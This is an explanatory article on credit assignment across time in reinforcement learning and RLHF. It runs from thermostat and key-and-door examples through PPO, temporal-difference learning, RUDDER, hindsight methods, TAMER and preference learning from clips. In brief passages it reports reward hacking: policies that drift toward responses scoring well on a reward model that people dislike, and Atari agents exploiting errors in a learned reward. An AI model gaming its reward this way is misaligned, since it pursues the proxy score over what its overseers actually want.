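# Credit assignment across time in reinforcement learning from human feedback, compared with classic reinforcement learning environments

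## How reinforcement learning and RLHF work

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which of many actions were responsible for a later result. It arises throughout reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies these methods to language models such as the ones behind ChatGPT, with a reward based on people's judgments of the model's writing.

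Suppose a person types a question, a language model produces two answers, and the person marks the second as better. The better answer is 300 tokens long, where a token is a word or piece of a word, and the model produces one token at a time. The person has supplied at most one bit of information, but training must change the probability of each of the 300 tokens. A correct name in the first sentence may have won the comparison, with everything after it padding, or the person may have liked a caveat near the end. A token's credit is the positive or negative weight with which training makes that token more or less likely. The credit assignment problem in RLHF is how to get 300 such weights from one judgment.

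### States, actions and returns

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, illustrates the basic terms with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The *state* is the room's current temperature. The *action* is to turn the heater on or off. The *reward* is 1 at every step when the temperature is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. Before training, it gives on and off equal probability. After many rounds of trial and error, it comes close to turning the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in one complete run.

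Turning the heater on in a room at 60°F earns nothing for a while, because the room needs several steps to reach 68°F. The reward of the moment is therefore a poor guide to whether the action was a good one. Reinforcement learning looks at the *return* instead: the sum of the rewards over a trajectory or, when the question is about one action, the sum from that action onward. Many applications also apply a *discount*, a factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards, so that the return from step t is

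$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

When the discount factor γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one, and when γ is 1 it counts in full.

Suppose that at 65°F turning the heater on leads to an average return of 8, leaving it off leads to 4, and the untrained policy does each half the time. The *value* of a state is the return expected if the current policy continues from there, which in this case is 6. The *advantage* of an action is its expected return minus the value of the state, which is +2 for "on" and −2 for "off". Both quantities depend on the policy as well as on the room. If the policy comes to choose "on" nine times in ten and the two average returns stay the same, the value rises to 7.6 and the advantage of "on" falls to 0.4, so choosing "on" even more often would raise the expected return only slightly.

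### The policy gradient

In practice the policy is a neural network, and learning means adjusting its parameters, written θ. The simplest method goes back to Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, who gave it the name REINFORCE. Williams showed that its adjustments follow, on average, the gradient of expected reward, which is the direction in which the expected reward climbs fastest. He showed this for tasks with immediate reward and for certain limited kinds of task with delayed reward. In current notation the average update is

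$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \big(G_t - b(s_t)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here J is the expected return, and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled action more likely. The bracket in front of it, the return minus a quantity b, sets the size and sign of the step. The algorithm runs the policy, records what it did and what followed, then makes each action more likely in proportion to the return that came after it.

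Lambert gives the full derivation. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, in which only the policy's terms depend on θ. The environment's terms therefore vanish from the gradient, so the algorithm can learn from sampled trajectories without a model of how fast the heater works. The gradient estimate is noisy, however, because the weight on each action includes the effects of everything that happened afterwards.

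The term b, called the *baseline*, reduces that noise. It may depend on the state but not on the action. Suppose the thermostat at 65°F has a policy with a single parameter, and increasing it raises the probability of "on" through the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When both actions have probability one half, the slope of the log-probability is +0.5 for "on" and −0.5 for "off". Without a baseline, a run in which the heater went on changes the parameter by 8 × 0.5 = 4, and a run in which it stayed off changes it by 4 × (−0.5) = −2. The average change is 1, which is in the right direction, but half of the runs make "off" more likely merely because its return was positive. With a baseline of 6, the changes become 2 × 0.5 = 1 and (−2) × (−0.5) = 1, so the average is still 1 and the noise is gone.

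A baseline does not change the average policy gradient. It adds the same weight, b(s), to every action in a state, so its average effect is b(s) times the gradient of the sum of the action probabilities. That sum is 1 for every θ, so its gradient is zero.

When the baseline is the value of the state, as in the example, the weight becomes an estimate of the advantage. Lambert lists six quantities that can serve as the weight, from the total reward of the trajectory to the advantage itself, and describes the advantage as the least noisy if it can be computed accurately. This is difficult because the learner is not given the value of a state and must estimate it. Much of the work on credit assignment consists of ways to make that estimate.

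### From comparisons to a reward

For a language model, the policy is the model itself. The *prompt* is the text it receives, the *response* is the whole text it writes in reply, and the *prefix* is the prompt plus the part of the response written so far. Given a prefix, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prefix before it. The log-probability of a 300-token response is therefore a sum of 300 terms, and the policy gradient puts a weight on each term.

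The weights have to come from a reward, but no formula exists for scoring how helpful an answer is. RLHF derives the reward from human comparisons. Researchers first developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games, where people compared short clips of behaviour. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that became standard for language models. OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, which only continued text, into the instruction-following InstructGPT. The procedure has three steps.

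The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This gives reinforcement learning a reasonable starting point.

In the second step, the contractors judged responses instead of writing them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey, gives the usual reason, which is that for many qualities, such as tone or politeness, people find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues used these pairs to train a *reward model*, a language model whose last layer they had replaced so that it outputs a single number for a given prompt and response.

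The link between that number and the human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. For a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l,

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where r is the score from the reward model. Equal scores mean an even chance that a person prefers either response. A lead of 1 means a chance of about 73 percent, and a lead of 2 about 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices that people actually made are as probable as possible under this formula.

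Two properties of these scores affect credit assignment. First, only differences between scores for the same prompt carry information. The two responses in a pair always answer the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the scores for that prompt changes none of the predicted choices. A score of 3 is therefore neither good nor bad without a point of comparison, which gives RLHF its own reason to use a baseline. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero, but a single shift for all prompts cannot determine what counts as a good score on each one. Second, the scores are noisy. Any two contractors agreed on a comparison about 73 percent of the time, and reward models trained on some contractors' preferences predicted those of the others with about 70 percent accuracy.

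A comparison also leaves out the reason for the choice. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public collection of human feedback on language models. Asked who is president of South Africa, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, perhaps because it gave the correct name, included a caveat or was fuller. The reward model has to learn from many thousands of other comparisons which features of a text people tend to prefer.

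### Optimising against the reward model

In the third step the language model writes responses to new prompts, about 31,000 of them in the case of InstructGPT. The reward model scores each finished response, and reinforcement learning raises the expected score. Pursued without restraint this goes wrong, because the reward model is only an approximation fitted to a limited set of texts. A policy that drifts far from those texts can reach responses that score well and that people would dislike. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for distance from the starting model, and maximises the average of

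$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

over prompts and sampled responses, where π_ref is the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a response ten times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 2.3, and β times 2.3 comes off its score. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and practitioners speak of the *KL penalty*. Since the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, the penalty splits into one charge per token, and Ouyang and colleagues applied it in that form. The reward model's score has no such natural division.

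For this step they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) had introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* for simulated robots and Atari games. Plain REINFORCE takes one step on each batch of samples and then discards the batch. PPO takes several steps, and it limits the damage this can do by tracking how far the probability of each sampled action has moved since the batch was drawn. With a typical setting, an action with a positive advantage gets no further push once its probability has grown by 20 percent, say from 0.10 to 0.12, and an action with a negative advantage gets none once its probability has fallen by 20 percent. This clipping removes the incentive to go further, but it puts no hard limit on the probability itself, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out. On seven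 simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, the method averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it. PPO also needs an estimated advantage for every action. It uses a second network, the *critic*, to predict value, and converts these predictions into advantages by generalized advantage estimation or a similar technique. In RLHF the critic is itself a large language model, which Ouyang and colleagues initialised from the reward model. It predicts a value after every token, so PPO can give different credit to different tokens of the same response.

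Contractors preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Some of that improvement came from the written demonstrations, but the result shows that one noisy score per response can be part of a very effective training procedure.

Since 2024, a growing share of reinforcement learning on language models has used rewards based on checks that a program can perform, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Lambert traces the name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, to work that autumn on Tülu 3, an openly documented model, and credits DeepSeek's R1 with making the method popular. A checker is harder to exploit than a reward model, and many such projects drop the KL penalty. The credit assignment problem remains, because the checker also usually returns a single *outcome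 reward*, one number for the finished response. If a solution has twenty correct lines and an error in the twenty-first, it scores 0, and the training algorithm must still determine how that 0 affects each token in the first twenty lines.

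## Assigning credit in a changing environment

A program that learns from its chess games has to spread a single result, a win, a loss or a draw, over all its moves. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces this credit assignment problem to Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, who wrote in 1961 that a vast number of internal decisions lie behind each ultimate success. Minsky considered the simplest answer, giving each of a million decisions one millionth of the credit. He accepted it only for programs whose decisions are largely independent of one another, and he expected such programs to have little problem-solving ability.

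Sutton studied the problem under its current name in his 1984 doctoral thesis at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*. The word "temporal" distinguishes it from the structural problem of deciding which parameters inside a neural network deserve the credit. Pignatelli and colleagues define the temporal problem as learning the influence of an action on an outcome from a finite amount of experience. The problem would be easy with unlimited experience, because the agent (the program that acts) could try every action in every state many times and average the outcomes.

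Delay is one reason a limited number of runs may not be enough, because any action between a cause and its result could also have produced that result. Another is that rewards may be rare. Suppose a reward requires ten correct choices in a row, each between two options. A random policy earns it in one run out of 1,024 on average, and REINFORCE without a baseline doesn't update the policy after the other 1,023 because their return is zero.

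A result may also come from something other than the agent's actions, even when it follows them immediately. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) includes a test with a single decision and no delay. Two actions lead to two states whose rewards average 1 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1.5, and occasionally an action leads to the other action's state. Even if each action always led to its own state, one try of the worse action would earn a higher reward than one try of the better action about 32 percent of the time.

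### A key and a door

In a small example that combines delay with chance, an agent starts beside a key and picks it up half the time. It then walks through nine rooms, each of which gives a reward of +0.5 or −0.5 at random, whatever the agent does. Ten steps after choosing whether to take the key, the agent reaches a door. If it has the key, the door opens and it receives a reward of 1; otherwise it receives nothing. The value of the starting state is 0.5, so the advantage of picking up the key is +0.5 and the advantage of leaving it is −0.5.

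The nine room payments sum to zero on average, but their sum has a standard deviation of 1.5, which is more than the reward for the door. In a random pair of runs, one with the key and one without, the run without the key has the higher return 24 percent of the time, and the two tie 17 percent of the time. To estimate the difference between the two choices with a standard error of 0.25, a quarter of its true size, the agent needs 72 runs of each. With 99 rooms instead of nine, it needs 792 of each.

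A baseline removes little of this noise. In the key example, the noise arises in the rooms, after the choice, so a number that depends only on the starting state cannot cancel it. The baseline removed all the noise in the thermostat example because the return there depended only on the state and the action.

Discounting makes the signal harder to detect in this example. A discount of 0.9 reduces the noise from the rooms from 1.5 to about 0.95, but it shrinks the door's reward by more, to 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, because the door is further away than any of the rooms. The signal falls from two thirds the size of the noise to a little over a third, so the agent now needs about 240 runs of each choice for the same relative precision. Discounting can also change which choice is best. If taking the key meant giving up an immediate reward of 0.4, it would be the better choice only without the discount.

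### Temporal-difference learning

Another way to avoid noise from later events is to update before they happen. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) contrasts conventional methods, which assign credit using the difference between a prediction and the final outcome, with temporal-difference methods, which use the difference between successive predictions. A forecaster predicting Saturday's weather can correct the prediction made on Thursday as soon as Friday, because Friday's prediction is already better.

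For a critic V, the temporal-difference error at step t is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The first two terms are the reward received and the prediction from the new state, and the last term is the old prediction. The update adds αδ_t to V(s_t), where the learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1.

In a row of ten states, the agent always moves right, and leaving the tenth state gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. There is no discount, the critic starts at zero for every state, and α is 1. In the first run, the first nine moves produce no error because the reward and both predictions are zero. The last move produces an error of 1, so the tenth state's value becomes 1. In the second run, the move from the ninth state to the tenth produces an error of 1, because the tenth state now has a value of 1 and the ninth still has 0. The correct value moves back one state per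 run and reaches the first state in the tenth run.

Practical learning rates are smaller, which makes the backward movement much slower. With α at 0.5, the first state's value is only 0.001 after ten runs and reaches 0.5 after nineteen.

A full-return, or Monte Carlo, method updates values at the end of the run, moving the value of every visited state towards the return that followed it. On this chain, with α at 0.5, all ten values are 0.5 after a single run. The disadvantage is that random variation in the rewards accumulates over the run. If each move also adds a random reward of +0.5 or −0.5, the full return from the first state includes ten random rewards and has a standard deviation of about 1.6. The one-step target includes only one, with a standard deviation of 0.5, though it also includes any error in the value of the next state.

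### Generalized advantage estimation and eligibility traces

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the technique used in PPO, covers the range between one step and the full return. It adds up temporal-difference errors with weights that shrink over time:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. When λ is 0, only the immediate error δ_t remains. When λ is 1, the intermediate value predictions cancel, and the sum equals the full return minus V(s_t). A higher λ relies less on the critic and more on the observed rewards, which reduces bias from the critic's errors but increases variance from noise in the rewards.

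In the key example, suppose that the critic is accurate and its input shows whether the agent has the key. Its prediction then rises from 0.5 to 1 at the pickup. With no discount, δ at that step is +0.5, which is the correct advantage, and with λ at 0 none of the noise from the rooms enters the estimate. With λ at 0.9, the noise is about 0.95, the same as with a discount of 0.9, but the signal keeps its full size. If the critic is instead untrained and predicts zero everywhere, the only error caused by the key occurs at the door, and with λ at 0.9 it reaches the pickup with a weight of 0.35.

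If the critic's input does not show whether the agent has the key, more training does not help. In every room, the critic's prediction averages over runs with the key and runs without it, so it stays at 0.5 and picking up the key produces no error. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of training one prediction on another. The same problem arises when the input is complete but the network has not yet learned to represent the relevant part.

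*Eligibility traces* give a similar weighting while a run is in progress. Each state has a trace, which rises by 1 when the agent visits the state and shrinks by a factor of γλ at every step. Each temporal-difference error updates every state in proportion to its trace. On the ten-state chain with λ at 0.9, the first state's trace has fallen to 0.9⁹, about 0.39, when the reward arrives, so the first state receives some credit in the first run instead of the tenth.

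The trace depends on how long ago the agent visited a state. Harutyunyan and colleagues object that this uses time as a stand-in for relevance. In the example with the key, when the critic is untrained, the last room before the door gets more credit for the open door than picking up the key does, although nothing the agent did in that room mattered.

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) measured how well eligibility traces work when rewards are long delayed. In its Trace-Back task, an agent makes 20 moves on a grid. Going up and then right gives a reward of -50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any other opening gives 50 immediately and nothing later. The moves after the first two are random and don't affect the reward. The learner has to raise its estimate of the delayed reward above 100 before going up and then right looks better than the other openings.

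The researchers used Q-learning, a temporal-difference method that stores a value for each action in each state, with eligibility traces and λ set to 0.9. It needed about 14,700 runs with a delay of 6 steps and about 187,000 with a delay of 20. They acknowledge that a full-return method solves this task very quickly, because the task was designed to make it hard to pass information backwards one prediction at a time.

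### Return decomposition

Arjona-Medina and colleagues' method, RUDDER, moves the reward to an earlier point in the run. An LSTM, a type of network with a memory, reads the sequence of states and actions in a finished run and learns to predict the total return at every step. Its memory can store an event such as the pickup of a key. *Reward redistribution* then gives each step a new reward equal to the change in the prediction at that step.

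Suppose the key example gives all its reward at the end. A well-trained network predicts 0.5 at the start and 1 after the pickup. The prediction then moves up or down by 0.5 in each room. It does not change at the door, because it already accounted for the door opening. The pickup therefore gets an immediate reward of 0.5. The expected reward after that is zero, so averaging the immediate reward is enough to learn the pickup's value, and noise from the rooms does not affect the estimate.

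The changes in the prediction may not add up to the true return, so RUDDER adds any difference to the final reward, which keeps the total for each run the same. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best policies also stay the same, even when the network predicts badly, although a poor redistribution can slow learning.

Their task, The Choice, resembles the key and the door. The first action decides which of two branches the agent enters and whether it earns a bonus. After that, random movements add to or subtract from a total that the agent receives only at the end. The table gives the average number of runs, over 100 trials, that each method needed to reliably choose the better branch.

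| Delay in steps | RUDDER | Full returns | Q-learning with traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 30 | 3,667 | 41,922 | 305,894 |

RUDDER's learning time hardly depends on the delay. Arjona-Medina and colleagues say its advantage over Q-learning grows exponentially with the delay, and they prove an exponential result for the bias of temporal-difference learning. The counts in the table grow more slowly than exponentially. When the delay triples, Q-learning takes a little under five times as long, and learning from full returns takes a little under four times as long. RUDDER's advantage is still large, and it increases with the delay.

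The researchers compared PPO with and without RUDDER on 52 Atari games. PPO with RUDDER learned faster on 32 games and finished with the higher score on 29. Those majorities are modest. If each version were equally likely to finish ahead on any game, the one with RUDDER would do so on 29 or more games about a quarter of the time. The improvement was clearest on four games that the researchers picked for their delayed rewards. In one of these, Bowling, RUDDER moved the reward from the end of the episode to the actions that steered the ball. The researchers also warn that the extra network takes time to train, has trouble with very long sequences and can create misleading rewards of its own.

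Later methods simplified the procedure. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes methods that skip the step-by-step predictions and directly fit rewards for each step that add up to the return. Another method, IRCR, gives every step the same share of the return, much like Minsky's one millionth. In a single run of the key example, the pickup and the nine rooms would receive identical rewards, and they could be distinguished only by averaging over many runs.

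### Hindsight credit assignment

The methods so far predict what will follow from an action. Harutyunyan and colleagues turned the question around and asked how likely it is, given what happened later, that the agent had taken a particular action. They write h(a|s, s_k) for the probability that the action in state s was a, given that the agent reached state s_k after k steps. The advantage is then

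$$A(s,a) = r(s,a) - \bar r(s) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k\ge 1}\left(\frac{h(a\mid s,s_k)}{\pi(a\mid s)} - 1\right)\gamma^k r_k\right]$$

where r̄(s) is the policy's average immediate reward in state s. If a later state gives no information about the action, h equals π, the bracket is zero, and the reward in that state drops out. If the action made the later state more likely, the bracket is positive.

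Suppose again that the rooms look the same with and without the key. Being in the fourth room gives no information about the earlier choice, so h is 0.5, the ratio is 1 and the room's reward has no effect. If the door opens, the agent must have taken the key, so h for "take the key" is 1, the ratio is 2 and the weight on the door's reward is +1. For "leave the key", h is 0 and the weight is −1. The door opens in half of the runs, so the averages are +0.5 and −0.5, which are the correct advantages. A single run in which the door opens also gives evidence about both actions, including the one the agent did not take.

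The benefit depends on what each state includes. If the state in each room includes whether the agent holds the key, every room reveals the earlier choice, so the ratio is no longer 1 and the noise from the rooms returns. An accurate critic does well in this case. In this example, hindsight is most useful when the state leaves out the key, which is also when one-step learning fails.

The main test of this point is a task called Delayed Effect. The agent makes one choice, passes through states that look alike on both branches, and ends in either a rewarding or a penalising state. Harutyunyan and colleagues averaged 100 runs of each method. An ordinary method that used its critic after three steps, while the branches still looked alike, could not learn a good estimate. Full returns solved that problem but did worse as the researchers added noise to the intermediate rewards. In one setting,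 the noise had a standard deviation of 2, compared with a final reward of 1. Hindsight based on later states performed best across the noise levels. A second version, which estimates how likely the action was given the total return, did about as well as full returns because it had to model the noise too.

In another task, Shortcut, each state in a chain offers a direct jump to the goal, and every step gives a reward of -1. When the policy rarely takes the jump, even 1,000 runs contain few examples of it, and the usual estimate of the jump's advantage is poor. The hindsight method stayed closer to the true advantage because it also learned about the jump from runs that took the long way.

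These are small diagnostic tasks, and Harutyunyan and colleagues left larger problems with deep networks to future work. The method needs a good estimate of h, which the agent has to learn while its policy is changing. The ratio also divides by the policy's probability. For an action with a probability of 0.01, it can be as large as 100, so small errors in h become large errors in credit. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) addresses the difficulty of estimating this ratio within a policy-gradient method.

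### CartPole

Assigning credit is much easier in many common test environments than in the key and door example. In CartPole, a standard beginner's task, a pole stands on a cart that rolls along a track. At each step, the agent pushes the cart left or right and receives a reward of 1. The run ends when the pole leans too far, the cart leaves the track or time runs out.

In pole balancing, rewards are frequent, and a bad push soon loses the agent much of the reward it could have earned. If the pole stays up for 20 more steps after one push and 200 after another, the returns are about 18 and 87, with a reward of 1 per step and a discount of 0.99. An early version of the problem, from 1983, was harder because the only signal was the failure at the end. The learning system's critic learned to turn that signal into an evaluation of each moment.

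The state in the cart-pole task consists of the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole. Very different sequences of pushes can lead to nearly the same state, and the future from there does not depend on how the agent reached it. A critic can therefore combine experience from many runs into one prediction. But if several actions would have led to the same state, the one the agent took deserves little credit for what follows. Pignatelli and colleagues list such *transpositions* among the main challenges of credit assignment.

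The agent must also learn how the environment changes, because it is not given the laws of motion. Pushing the cart to the right can steady a pole that leans right but topple one that leans left, and gravity keeps acting on the pole between pushes. Temporal-difference learning includes the effects of these dynamics in its value estimates by comparing its predictions before and after each observed movement.

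## Human feedback on agents acting in simulated environments

RLHF for language models differs from CartPole in its reward, which comes from people instead of the environment, and in its actions, which add tokens to a text instead of pushing a cart in a physics simulation. Earlier work on games and simulated robots changes only the source of the reward, so it separates the effect of human feedback from the effect of language.

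### TAMER

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, in which a human trainer watches an agent and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The agent receives no reward from the environment. It learns to predict the feedback the trainer would give to each action in each state, and takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.

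A TAMER agent does not add up future feedback, which is equivalent to using a discount of 0. Knox and Stone reason that the trainer has already considered the consequences of each action. In Mountain Car, one of their two test tasks, a car in a valley must roll back and forth to gain enough momentum to reach the top of a hill. A trainer who understands this can approve of driving away from the goal, although the benefit comes many steps later. In the key and door example, a trainer who knows about the door would immediately approve of picking up the key, so the random rewards in the nine rooms would not matter.

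Knox and Stone write that the usual credit assignment problem is no longer present when the trainer is attentive, but this is only because the trainer solves it, which requires knowledge of the task. They left tasks with hidden behaviour or delayed results to future work.

The remaining delay is the trainer's reaction time. In their version of Tetris, the agent places less than one piece per second, so a key press clearly refers to the latest move. In Mountain Car, it acts about every 150 milliseconds, which is too fast for a person to judge each action separately. The algorithm therefore spreads each press over recent steps. If a step began t_i seconds before the press and ended t_{i−1} seconds before it, its credit is

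$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

where f is the probability density of the delay between an action and the press meant for it. The credit is the probability that the trainer was responding to that step, and the credits add up to 1. Knox and Stone set f to zero below 0.2 seconds, because people cannot respond faster than that. They illustrate the method with a gamma distribution, which rises quickly and tails off slowly, but for Mountain Car they used a uniform distribution between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds.

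Suppose a person presses the feedback button just as a 150-millisecond step ends. That step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25 percent, and the two before that get 37.5 percent each. The algorithm compares the feedback with the credit-weighted average of its predictions for these steps, then corrects the predictions. Like an eligibility trace, this method uses timing to assign credit to actions. Timing is more reliable here because human reaction times vary much less than the delay between an action and its effects.

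Human feedback made learning much faster for agents trained with TAMER, but in Tetris it did not take them nearly as far as the best automatic methods. Nine people trained Tetris agents, which cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. Most trainers had stopped by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further. Sarsa(λ), a temporal-difference method with eligibility traces, reached about 30 lines per game after hundreds of games. The best automatic method, a genetic algorithm, learned nothing in its first 500 games but eventually cleared 586,103 lines per game. In Mountain Car, nineteen people trained TAMER agents, which beat a well-tuned Sarsa(λ) agent for the first five attempts and performed about as well as it did after that.

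It is also unclear what a key press measures. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrast TAMER with COACH, a later method that treats feedback as a sample of the advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the agent usually does. Under this interpretation, a trainer may stop praising a good action once the agent takes it reliably. Knox and Stone similarly suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, but they had not tested this.

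### Comparisons of short clips

TAMER needs a person to watch the agent learn, which is impractical for an Atari agent that needs thousands of hours of play. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked for feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's experience. Contractors watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, rated them equal or said they could not tell. Atari clips covered 25 steps, and robot clips 15 to 60.

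From these choices, the researchers trained a network to predict a reward r̂ for every step. They used the Bradley-Terry formula, with the sum of the predicted rewards in a clip as its score:

$$P(\text{clip 1} \succ \text{clip 2}) = \sigma\left(\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t) - \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t,a^2_t)\right)$$

Training raises the predicted rewards in the clip the person chose and lowers those in the other. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 percent chance that the person answered at random, since people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious.

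An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trained the agent on the predicted rewards, while new comparisons kept improving the predictions. Each clip lasted only 25 steps, but the Atari agents used a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away still counted for 37 percent of its full value. The comparisons supplied the reward for each step, but the learning algorithm still had to work out which earlier actions had led to it, so the classic credit assignment problem remained, unlike in TAMER.

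On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. On seven Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave more mixed results. The agent learned substantially on most games, but with human feedback it never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than the same algorithm trained on the real score. The contractors who compared the clips had approved of any progress towards passing another car, which gave the agent useful feedback before it could pass one. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, from 900 comparisons collected in under an hour.

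A follow-up paper, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), added human demonstrations to the clip comparisons and tested agents on nine Atari games. The agents beat pure imitation in seven games, but some exploited errors in the learned reward.

### Why clips help to locate credit

Suppose an agent shoots an enemy ship at step 40 of a 100-step run and loses its own ship at step 70. If the two events matter equally, comparing the whole run with an uneventful one shows only that the events cancel out. A 25-step clip starting at step 30 includes only the shot, and one starting at step 60 includes only the loss. Comparing each clip with an uneventful one shows that the shot is good and the loss is bad.

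One choice between two clips does not identify which of the 25 steps mattered, but choices involving overlapping clips can narrow it down. A clip that ends at step 39 stops just before the shot, and one that ends at step 41 includes it. If people prefer the second clip, but not the first, to an uneventful one, the network has to place the reward near step 40, because it applies the same function to every step of every clip. Real clips rarely overlap this closely, so the network relies on similar events in many runs.

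*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that comparisons do not determine a unique reward for each step. For example, adding the same amount to every step's reward leaves all comparisons between clips of equal length unchanged. In *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf (2024) argue that standard methods do not address which parts of a clip led to the person's choice. They estimate the importance of each state with a model that predicts how the world will change, then encourage the learned rewards to follow that importance. This sped up learning on simulated walking and object-handling tasks.

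Shorter clips would locate credit more precisely, but people need time to understand what a clip shows. Christiano and colleagues found that, on the robot tasks, single frames would have required significantly more comparisons to get the same results. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. The researchers therefore chose the shortest clips for which judging time grew in proportion to length, so that contractors did not spend most of their time working out what was happening.

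### Partial return or regret

A short clip may also end before an action takes effect. In the key and door example, a clip of the agent picking up the key contains no reward because the door is ten steps away. Whether people prefer that clip to one where the agent leaves the key depends on what they are judging.

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people compare the *partial return*, the sum of the rewards inside each clip. They also told the contractors to consider only what they saw happen in the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead compare *regret*, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones available:

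$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

Here V* is the expected return from a state if the agent acts optimally from then on, and Q* is the expected return if it first takes the action in the clip and then acts optimally. The difference V* − Q* is zero for the best action and positive for any other. The preferred clip tends to be the one with less regret.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024) propose a third model in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. In their model, people judge a clip by its *bootstrapped return*, which is the partial return plus the value they expect from the clip's last state. The table applies all three models to pairs of one-step clips from the key and door example and gives the probability, from the Bradley-Terry formula, that a person prefers the first clip. In the second row, both agents have the key.

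| Pair of clips | Partial return | Regret | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the key / leaves it | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| Room pays +0.5 / pays −0.5 | 73% | 50% | 73% |
| Door opens / stays shut | 73% | 50% | 73% |

Partial return credits the door and rooms where the agent got lucky, and the learning algorithm has to trace the door's reward back to the key. Regret instead credits picking up the key, the only decision that matters. An agent that reaches the door without the key has no better action left, so failing there adds no regret.

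Knox and colleagues built a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid to test the first two models on people. A van earns 50 dollars for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and loses a small amount for each move. Participants learned the rules, played the game, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. Removing participants who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

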